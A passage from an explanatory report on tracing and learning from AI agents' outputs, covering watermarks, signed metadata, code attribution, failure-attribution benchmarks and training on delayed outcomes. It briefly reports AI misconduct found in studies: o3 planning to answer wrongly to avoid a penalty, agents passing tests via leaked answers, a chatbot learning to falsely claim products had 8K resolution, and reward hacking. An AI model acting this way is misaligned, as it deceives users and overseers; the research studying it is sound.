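OpenAI followed in October. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the company would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, while customers building software on its models could opt in. OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken the mark.

Even correctly detecting a watermark may not show who wrote the text. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) found that Claude's mark also appears in text the model has only proofread. If the pump company's lawyer had written clause 14 herself and asked Claude to correct the punctuation, the clause could carry the same mark as one Claude had drafted.

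*VOW* (2026) points out that if only the provider has the key needed to check for a mark, the customer must show the provider the confidential text and can't verify the answer. That would be awkward in a dispute where the provider might have to pay. Some schemes let anyone check the mark, but they often need hundreds of tokens. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its text detector first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

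### Signed metadata and what platforms do with it

Pictures, audio and video can carry their history in the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A cryptographic link ties the manifest to the file, so someone can't simply attach the manifest to a different file.

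Suppose the pump company's brochure contains an AI-generated picture with a safety valve in the wrong place. If the manifest is still attached, it may show which service made the picture and when, and the company can look for a run at that time. A signer could presumably include a run number too. But OpenAI tells users of its public checking tool that the result doesn't identify who created a file or why.

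A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the whole file is unchanged or that the signed statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that checking software can detect changes to the manifest and to most of the file, but not to an "exclusion range" that the signature leaves out.

The more common problem is that the manifest disappears. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. Audits of platforms' labels provide the best available evidence on how platforms handle the manifest. In October 2025, the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33 per cent). When Indicator posted more than 200 new items in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67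 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

The missing labels do not measure how often platforms strip manifests. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit, so OpenAI's signals evidently reached those platforms. Several platforms missed images from Meta AI, which marks its files differently. A platform may also read the manifest without displaying a label, or display a label but delete the manifest from the copy that visitors download, which is as bad for tracing as having no manifest.

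A watermark can help recover a lost manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests hiding a pointer to the manifest in the image, where it is more likely to survive an upload. OpenAI now adds both a manifest and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to its images. OpenAI's checking tool gives no definite result if it finds neither.

### Labels on AI-written code

Programmers usually keep code in Git, a system that saves each set of changes as a commit with an author, a date and a message. A coding agent can end the message with a trailer, such as a "Co-Authored-By" line with the agent's name. Suppose a programmer at the pump company used an agent to write a stock-ordering program, and six months later the program orders too few seals. Git shows who committed the faulty line, and the trailer shows which agent helped, but neither identifies the agent's run.

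Nobody knows what share of AI-written code has such a label. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found AI-written commits in 6,699 code repositories by searching for known agents' logins, email addresses, names and trailers. Such a search misses commits in which a programmer pasted in code from a chatbot and left no sign of it.

The available figures for disclosed AI use are low. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project, for disclosures of AI use. In 2026, the median disclosure rate was 4.56 per cent among eight mainstream scientific projects and 0.43 per cent among 11 quantum-computing projects. All eight mainstream projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the quantum projects do. Averages can mislead because one person's habits may dominate a project. In one project, half of the year's commits had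 a disclosure, and a single maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits from three years of a university course and found no AI co-author trailers, although some students named AI tools in their project descriptions.

Programmers may also mention an AI tool without making clear what it did. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found that most developers acknowledged AI in some way, but very few credited it with writing code. Fear of criticism seems to be one reason, though commits that explicitly credited AI received only slightly more scrutiny.

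Open-source projects differ on whether contributors must disclose AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8 per cent of projects' AI policies require disclosure and 46.6 per cent give no guidance on it. The popular Python package *requests* tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags and take responsibility for every line. That rule makes a person accountable but removes a clue that an investigator could use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that projects often recommend trailers, but it did not establish whether contributors comply.

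A format that records the origin of each line could connect finished code to the run that produced it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from a coding-tool maker, records which lines an AI model contributed, which model it was, and the related conversation. An investigator could trace a faulty line to the instruction that produced it if somebody kept the conversation. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams that need better tracing, and notes that the standard doesn't prescribe how to store the records.

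These labels also have to stay correct after later edits. Git identifies a commit by a hash, which changes when programmers combine commits or rewrite the project's history, so a record filed under the old hash may no longer match a commit. *agentdiff*, a program that follows the Agent Trace format, gives each record its own permanent identifier to avoid this. But the identifier doesn't show where the code is now. If somebody inserts ten lines at the top of a file, a record that refers to lines 40 to 60 points to the wrong code until software updates it. If somebody rewrites half of those lines by hand, it is unclear whether the label should remain. No one seems to have measured how often such labels are still correct after months of editing.

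### Model, user or run

The four methods differ in how precisely they can identify a source, and companies have often deployed less precise versions than the methods allow.

| Method | Most precise link possible | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Search of stored outputs | A single run, if the store includes run numbers | Sora's search traced videos to the product |
| Watermark without an identifier | The provider or model | Claude, and ChatGPT text in the EU |
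| Watermark with an identifier | A user or a run, depending on the number of bits | Research |
| C2PA manifest | Whatever the signer includes, possibly a run | OpenAI's checking tool confirms the service but not the user |
| Commit trailer | The tool, with Git naming the person who committed | Common in some projects and absent in others |
| Agent Trace | The model and conversation behind each line | Draft standard with early users |

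Combining methods would avoid some of these limits. A 16-bit watermark identifying the pump company would let the provider search only that customer's outputs instead of a billion outputs. The search could then find the January drafts even if the contract were too short to hold a run number. This works only if the provider put the company's identifier in the text and kept the drafts until September. If the company records the run number with each draft and signed contract, it needs such a search only for text copied out of those files.

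## Experiments: finding the responsible step in a log

Even if the pump company has matched the contract to the right run and the log is complete, somebody still has to read the log to find which step put 1 per cent into clause 14. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models can do this, usually on logs in which human experts have already marked the step at fault.

### The Who&When benchmark

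Most of these tests use Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), a program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and people designed the team for the other 58. The logs average nine steps in the first group and 29 in the second.

Experts discussed each log until they agreed on the responsible agent and the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A model then reads the log. Agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it names the right step. Naming the step is harder because one agent may act many times in a run.

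The first results were poor. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model reading each log in one go named the right agent slightly more than half the time, but the right step only about 13 per cent of the time. The model found the right step most often when it read one step at a time and decided after each whether it was the mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5 per cent on the short logs and 8.8 per cent on the long ones.

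Reading a log in parts doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with much more detailed logs. Step accuracy was 28.1 per cent when the model read the whole log at once, 16.7 per cent when it read step by step, and 12.9 per cent when it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. They suspect that the step-by-step prompts grew too long for the model to use well.

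### Specialised systems and newer models

*AgenTracer* (2025) describes a small model trained by reinforcement learning to find the faulty step. Its developers knew the faulty step in each training example because they had planted an error or rerun a failed run with a step changed. *AgenTracer* reports that the model beat much larger general models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18 per cent. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* presents CHIEF, a system that turns the log into a graph of causes and works backwards from the failure.

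General models have since caught up. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply asked recent models to name the responsible step.

| Method | Step accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step (short) or the last (long) | 16% | 12% |
| Original results, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
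| CHIEF, February 2026 | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, October 2026 | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, October 2026 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, October 2026 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

On the long logs, no small open model got above 10.7 per cent when asked in the same way as these models, so Zheng and colleagues understate the difference when they call it modest. But the samples are small. The percentages fit a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so 39.3 per cent would be 11 of the 28 long logs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 58 per cent.

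Small models' internal activations also seem to contain more information about the responsible step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations as it read the logs. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs, while the model's own answers reached at most 14.3 per cent. Part of this gap may arise because the classifier was trained on examples of the experts' choices and the model wasn't. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations, and beat the strongest rival method it was tested against by 5.65 percentage points on the short logs and 9.19 on the long ones. A company could use such a method even if its agent runs on a closed model, because a separate open model reads the logs.

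*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, but that accuracy still falls as the logs get longer.

### Recording what each agent saw

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full instructions and context they received. Chen and colleagues judged that this omission makes at least 21 per cent of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. For TraceElephant, they saved every request and reply by placing software between the agents and the model, which required no change to the agents.

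The researchers then removed parts of the record and retested the best log-reading method. With the full record, it found the right step 30 per cent of the time. This fell to 23 per cent without the metadata, such as each agent's configuration and the design of the system, 19 per cent without the inputs, and 17 per cent without either. Better models than those tested now exist, but they still can't recover a template that wasn't stored.

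Early mistakes were the hardest to find in logs from Magentic-One, the system with the hand-designed team. Step accuracy was 8 per cent for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52 per cent for those in the last third. Fetching the 2022 template would be an early mistake. Nothing in the log would look wrong before the agent wrote clause 14, and the mistake might not be visible even then.

### Why experts disagree about the step at fault

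All these scores rest on the assumption that the experts marked the right step, but which step is right depends on how "responsible" is defined. For example, if the agent fetched the 2022 template, a checking agent missed the 1 per cent limit, and the company signed, either the fetch or the missed check could count as the responsible step.

Who&When assigns responsibility to the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the loss, which here is the fetch. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checking agent is responsible, because its job was to catch such mistakes and the contract could still have been saved. Naagarajan and Streif look for the first action that makes the right result impossible, which here would be the signing. A company might reasonably want all three answers from the same log.

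Experts often disagree even when they share a definition. Before they discussed their choices, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports far less agreement. Three experts spent about 346 hours in total reading 289 logs. They could mark as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on which strategy the agents should have followed. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. For example, one expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept that it started by writing code. The lack of guidance probably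 increased the disagreement, but an investigator at the pump company might not get much guidance either.

In and colleagues conclude that models are better at this task than Who&When suggests. They ran each model several times, ranked the steps by how often the model identified them as responsible, and compared this with the experts' ranking. A perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random guesses. This test is fairer, but the score of 0.44 suggests that the benchmark only partly explains the models' earlier poor results. Combining models from different companies raised the best score on long logs to 0.50, so an investigator would do better to get a shortlist of steps from several models than a single answer from one.

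People agree much more about the kind of cause of a failure. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on software tasks into categories and reached an agreement score of 0.929. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833 on the same scale. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures by an agent serving simulated airline and shop customers in the τ-bench benchmark. They replayed each run and found an action that made success impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. For these failures, their labels mark the point where it gave up, usually near the end. On three sets of such failures, always choosing the last step, without reading the log, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time.

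They therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. The original result on Who&When's long logs, 8.8 per cent, is below the 12 per cent from always naming the last step, but the best recent systems clearly beat that rule.

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves, since they then know where the error is. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *BLADE* (2026), which uses this benchmark, had to remove metadata that could have shown a model where the error was. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

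### Testing a step by changing it

Shah objects that a model judging from text can only pick up correlations, and cites an accuracy of about 14 per cent at identifying the responsible step on Who&When. That figure is out of date, but the objection still applies to a model that identifies the right step half the time. An investigator who can rerun the agent can instead change the suspected step and see whether the outcome changes.

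*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) automates this. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The software applies each correction separately and recomputes the later steps. A step counts as responsible if any of its corrections makes the run succeed. Across school mathematics, programming, web research and medical browsing, these corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent. The rate was lowest for web research, at 21.9 per cent, because better reasoning can't supply a fact the search didn't find.

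On the web and medical tasks, a model judged these repairs by predicting whether the changed run would have succeeded, without a real rerun. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each, about nine in ten were genuine. The model proposing corrections could see the right answer but was instructed not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered results by 21 percentage points on web research and six on medical browsing, made little difference in mathematics, and slightly improved results in programming.

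A successful correction also doesn't prove that the original step was at fault. If the agent had correctly copied 1 per cent from the wrong template, changing the copying step to "10 per cent" would still fix the contract. An investigator using this method would blame the copying as well as the fetch.

Chen and colleagues found that letting the investigating model rerun the system from a suspected step, instead of only reading the log, raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent on the same failures. This small gain may understate the benefit of rerunning, which takes a lot of extra work, because answers were scored against experts' labels. If a rerun showed that the experts had blamed the wrong step, the correct answer would count as an error.

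Making runs easy to alter can also make the agent less accurate. Bonagiri and colleagues required their agent to write its work as typed steps with explicit links between them, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 88.1 to 75.0 per cent. The repairs brought it back to 88.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues instead recorded the traffic between the agent and the model, which should avoid this loss because the agent can work as usual.

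### What a pass or fail hides

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue for reading the logs of successful runs too. An agent can pass a test by finding the answer in a blog post or looking up the finished fix in a later version of the code. It can also do damage while passing the test. Earlier evaluations had found customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

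Their main example is the airline part of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse, then used models and manual checks to find out why. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Across 13 models, the average rate of success on all five attempts was 20.8 per cent for the full set of tasks and 40.0 per cent for the sound ones, which implies about 1.6 per cent for the flawed ones. Naagarajan and Streif's airline failures come from the same benchmark, so some of them may have been caused by flawed tasks rather than by the agent.

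Logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo succeeded about equally often, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the analysis is for, because its purpose determines which errors matter. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, should accept some false alarms, since people can check them by hand. The analyst should then make sure the log includes everything needed to judge the behaviour being studied, write precise criteria for it, and compare a model's labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write the criteria. Finally, the analyst should count how often the behaviour occurs in successes and in failures. Even a large difference doesn't justify a causal claim without an experiment.

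This approach relies on language models to read logs, and they make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task, which seems right if the log contains the answer. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a model whether τ-bench runs had succeeded, it called 99 per cent of them failures, but success depended on the final state of a database, which the conversation didn't show. The pump company would probably get a more reliable answer by asking which runs used the 2022 template than by asking which step was at fault.

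### Reasoning traces as evidence

Kirgis and colleagues consider the reasoning trace especially important because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. In one trace they quote, OpenAI's o3 model planned to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its final answer showed no sign of the idea.

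A trace is therefore better evidence that the model considered something than that it didn't. If the January trace contains "A-rated supplier, accept its terms", the investigator has a strong lead. If the trace doesn't mention the rating, the rating may still have influenced the choice. Altered replays could settle this. If the limit was usually 1 per cent with the rating and 10 per cent without it, the rating affected the choice even though the trace omitted it. Repeating this for other inputs and contracts would show how often the model's traces omit something that affected the result.

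When the provider returns only a summary, the investigator can't tell whether the model never mentioned the rating or the summary omitted it. A summary may also leave out options the model rejected, or a brief thought like o3's that had no effect on the answer. It also doesn't preserve the exact wording, so a search for a phrase from the 2022 template could miss the run.

The company can partly make up for this by storing everything it sends to the model. Chen and colleagues argue that the biggest gap in most logs is the missing input to each model call, rather than missing reasoning. Their comparison supports the point about inputs, but they removed inputs and metadata while keeping the reasoning text, so it doesn't show how much a full trace would add.

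## Experiments: training models on results that arrive late

Finding the faulty step lets the pump company fix its template library, but improving the model requires training it on how its contracts turned out. A single contract can take eight months to produce a result. Researchers who study this kind of training mostly avoid the wait by using events that have already happened, simulating the months in between, or rewarding a step according to how well someone expects it to turn out.

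### Forecasts of events that have since happened

The question "Will the foundry deliver by 1 September?", asked in January, will have a definite answer by September, so nobody has to label the forecast by hand. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model on questions of this kind. They froze a collection of news articles at a cut-off date, generated a yes-or-no question about a later event, and showed the model only what publishers had released by that date. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later articles to establish what had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so the model in training couldn't influence its verdicts. All the events came after the end of the trained model's original training data, so it couldn't have remembered the answers.

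For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability p. Its reward was ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average reward by stating the probability it believes. If the true chance is 70 per cent, answering 0.7 gives an average reward of −0.61, while answering 0.9 gives −0.76. The model made four forecasts per question, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely.

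Turtel and colleagues compared models using the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that the castings will be late. It scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they are late and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they arrive on time. Always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. The researchers also measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

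| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27 per cent and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat an untrained one seven times its size. However, the model's score before training was 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent, so part of the gain probably came from the model becoming less overconfident.

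The model trained on 5,120 questions, with forecasts made days to several weeks ahead. Turtel and colleagues did all the training on events that were already over, and didn't test a deployed model that keeps learning as the outcomes of its own forecasts become known.

Forecasts are easier to train on than contract drafts because a forecast doesn't change the event. Once the castings are late, a trainer can work out the reward for 70 per cent, 20 per cent or any other answer the model might have given, so the trainer doesn't need propensities. A different clause 14 could have changed what happened, but the company saw the result of only one version.

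### A simulated business with delayed consequences

A simulator can produce results for a model's choices as well as its predictions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which a model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation. The model can search the sales records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and edit a notebook, which is its only memory of earlier days.

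The model's mistakes take time to show. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't include the customers who left without buying, so demand looks lower than it is. Restaurants that receive short deliveries order less in later weeks. The model can prevent short deliveries with a standing instruction to buy missing goods locally, but local goods cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price and use up cash it needs for stock.

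Six businesses each have three versions of the same quarter. In the normal version, short deliveries don't drive customers away. In the customer-loss version, a customer cuts its orders by two-thirds after three weeks of deliveries that are 10 per cent short. The supplier-shock version adds a cheap supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. All three look identical on the first morning, so a model has to work out from events which version it is in.

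Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks and got 859 valid results. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed rule that places orders based on the last 14 days of sales.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
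| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |

A program that follows experienced wholesalers' practices earned $10,795, so the tasks left plenty of room for improvement.

The notebooks show that models often identified a problem and then didn't act on it. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters, played by nine of the models, in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4 per cent), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. It also extended protection to all six restaurants within three mornings in only 12 of the 323 (3.7 per cent). The second figure understates some models' performance, because a model that had protected every restaurant from the start could not extend protection further.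 GPT-6 Astra, for example, had covered 93.5 per cent of its customers' product lines by day 14 of the customer-loss quarters. But Grok 4.7 had covered only about 4 per cent, and it noted the link between its shortfalls and falling orders in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time.

In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol ran short of a product and noted that it should stock more, but it raised its orders in only eight. When the researchers reran those episodes, placing the orders the model had noted, the quarter's net value rose by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales.

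Claude Fable 5.1 protected more product lines later in the quarter whether or not it had lost orders. In customer-loss quarters, the share it protected rose from 23 per cent on day 14 to 36 per cent on day 88. In normal quarters, where it had lost no orders, the share rose from 13 to 39 per cent. None of the nine models clearly increased its protection more when customers were leaving. A real company could easily mistake such a rise for learning from lost orders, because its log has no second version of the same quarter to compare.

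Bansal and colleagues also found new evidence on how much a provider's reasoning summaries leave out. In the 91 decisions they examined, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had recorded in their notebooks why they held back an order. None of the summaries included the reason. DeepSeek's model returns its full reasoning, which explained 43 of 45 such decisions. A company that kept the summaries but not the notebooks would have lost all 91 explanations.

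### Copying old runs or restarting from them

The stored runs can also be training data. The obvious method is to train a model to imitate the most successful ones. Bansal and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.6-35B to reproduce 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs on four of the businesses. The model became much better at predicting the next token in runs that weren't in its training data.

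They then placed it in 24 stored situations from day 60 and let it finish the quarter. It never beat the profit of the stored run, and 17 of the 24 attempts ended early, mostly because of badly formed tool calls. A plausible explanation is that the providers had withheld the reasoning behind the original calls. The strongest model made about 25 model calls a day, and the copy imitated this pace without the reasoning that had kept track of it. Before this training, the same model had beaten the stored run only once in 24 attempts. On the seven attempts that the copy finished, it earned somewhat more than the model had before the training, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The stored actions may therefore have had some value, but the missing reasoning seems to have made them poor examples to imitate.

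The other method uses the stored run as a place to start. The software rebuilds the business exactly as it was on a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the model plays from there to the end of the quarter four times. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it earns more than the stored run did, and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each reward R with the average R̄ of the four:

advantage = (R − R̄) / R̄

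If one attempt in four succeeds, R̄ is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = +3 and each of the others gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model can learn nothing from the comparison. Half of the 16 starting situations produced a mix of successes and failures. The four attempts share the same past and later chance events, so any difference between them comes from the model's choices.

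Two alternative rewards worked badly. When the reward was the profit in dollars, an attempt that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, so any attempt that finished looked excellent by comparison. The share of attempts that finished fell to 69 per cent, compared with 94 per cent under the simple reward. An earlier version rewarded each morning's order of onions alone. The reward rose but the quarter's profit fell, because products share lorries, storage and cash. Athey and colleagues used clickbait to illustrate this danger of relying on one surrogate.

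Bansal and colleagues tested the restarting method on Qwen3.8-27B, using a sixth business kept out of all development work. Over 12 quarters, the trained model lost $4,495 on average and the untrained one lost $5,984 with the same instructions. The gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly −$700 to +$3,700, so training may have had no effect on profit.

Training changed the model's behaviour more clearly than its profit. The untrained model cancelled its protection of a customer 5.8 times per quarter, and the trained one did so once. This didn't clearly raise profit because the model kept its promises to customers without holding enough stock to meet them. It had less than a day's stock on average, while its suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver, and it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. An instruction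 the researchers had added to limit spoilage may have been partly responsible.

The two tests used different base models and different instructions, and the restarting experiment consisted of only 64 attempts, so the results don't show that restarting beats copying in general. Restarting also requires an environment that can resume from a saved state. The pump company can restore its software to its state on 14 January, but it can't do the same with the foundry.

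### Using the ending to credit earlier steps

Both methods score each run as a whole, as either a success or a failure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Outcomes to Actions* why this works less well as runs get longer. A correct early step may be followed by a mistake 20 steps later, so the same step can get a good reward in one run and a bad one in another. Many common training methods give every step in a run the same credit, and the resulting noise can make training unstable.

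Several methods use a run's known outcome to identify which steps mattered. In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the model reads its whole failed run, picks at most three steps that contributed to the failure, and writes a correction for each. In the contract case, it might pick the step that fetched the 2022 template and write "check that the template is current". The software then calculates the model's word probabilities at that step with and without the correction. Training moves the probabilities without the correction towards those with it, and only at the chosen steps. Eventually the model should check the template without needing the correction.

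Yeo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of tasks that require many tool calls.

| Method | BFCL v3, average success | AppWorld, average success |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Final result only (GRPO) | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Corrections applied to the whole run (SDPO) | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| HINT-SD | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Each training step also took less than half as long as with a method that gives feedback on every turn. In a separate test, the model received the same correction either at the start of a new attempt or just before the chosen step. On BFCL v3, the correction raised the success rate by 2.7 points when given at the start and by 8.7 points when given just before the chosen step.

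How well the method works depends on which steps it chooses. Yeo and colleagues compared its choices with another model's reading of the same runs. The two models chose exactly the same step for 85 per cent of the tool errors, but only 57 per cent of the mistakes in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. No people checked either model's choices. Fetching an outdated template produces no error message, so it belongs with the harder cases.

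Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, avoid asking the model for an explanation. Their software measures how probable each recorded action was for the model that took it, then measures this again after adding the run's ending to the context. The ratio of the two gives a weight:

ratio = probability score with the ending / probability score without it

Suppose a successful run has four steps with ratios of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1, so the ratios are also the weights, and the first step gets twice the normal share of the reward. The software then compares this weighted reward with the weighted rewards of other runs that passed through the same situation.

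This gave a model of only 1.5 billion parameters a success rate of 96.4 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 79.4 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A method that makes the same comparisons without the weights scored 90.9 and 73.8 per cent. The closest competing method on WebShop scored 78.7 per cent, too small a difference to show which is better. Dividing by the original probability seems to help, since the WebShop figure was 75.8 per cent without it.

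Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that the weights measure relevance in hindsight, not cause. If a run ends with a contract based on the 2022 template, that ending makes the earlier fetch look more probable. It may do the same for a step that named the file "contract_2022", even though that step had no influence on the clause. The weights also don't help with a failed run whose reward is zero, since any weight times zero is zero.

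These methods would need more than one old contract to work on. RELACE needs the model that took the actions, or at least its probabilities, and it used eight attempts at each task. Its longest runs had 50 steps and ended with a clear result. The pump company has one run for the January contract, and the result came in September from a different department.

### Showing raters a simulated outcome

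Much of the training that makes chatbots helpful depends on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too optimistic.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate a response. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see which products have the feature. With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that unsuitable televisions had 8K resolution. Customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. With hindsight, raters first saw whether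 the product met the customer's need, and the chatbot learned to admit when no product did.

A language model played both the customer and the rater during training, but 200 people took part in the final test. The researchers scored each person's decision as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
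|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for record-keeping. A company that logged only the ratings given at the end of each conversation would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

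Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to reduce deception. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This seems right, but a bad simulator can still teach bad decisions. If it assumed that suppliers always deliver on time, a rater would see no harm in a 1 per cent limit and would prefer whichever contract had the lower price. The shopping task was also unusually easy to simulate, since finding the outcome mostly meant looking up a product's features. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need better simulations.

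### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Training on outcomes rewards any way of getting a good result, including ways the trainer would reject if they understood them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is particularly hard to spot when an early step that looks harmless sets up a later one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping later results out of the reward for each step. This is the method that Lindner described on AXRP. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training target for a step is its own reward plus everything the model expects to earn afterwards. MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's judgement, made in advance:

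- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be

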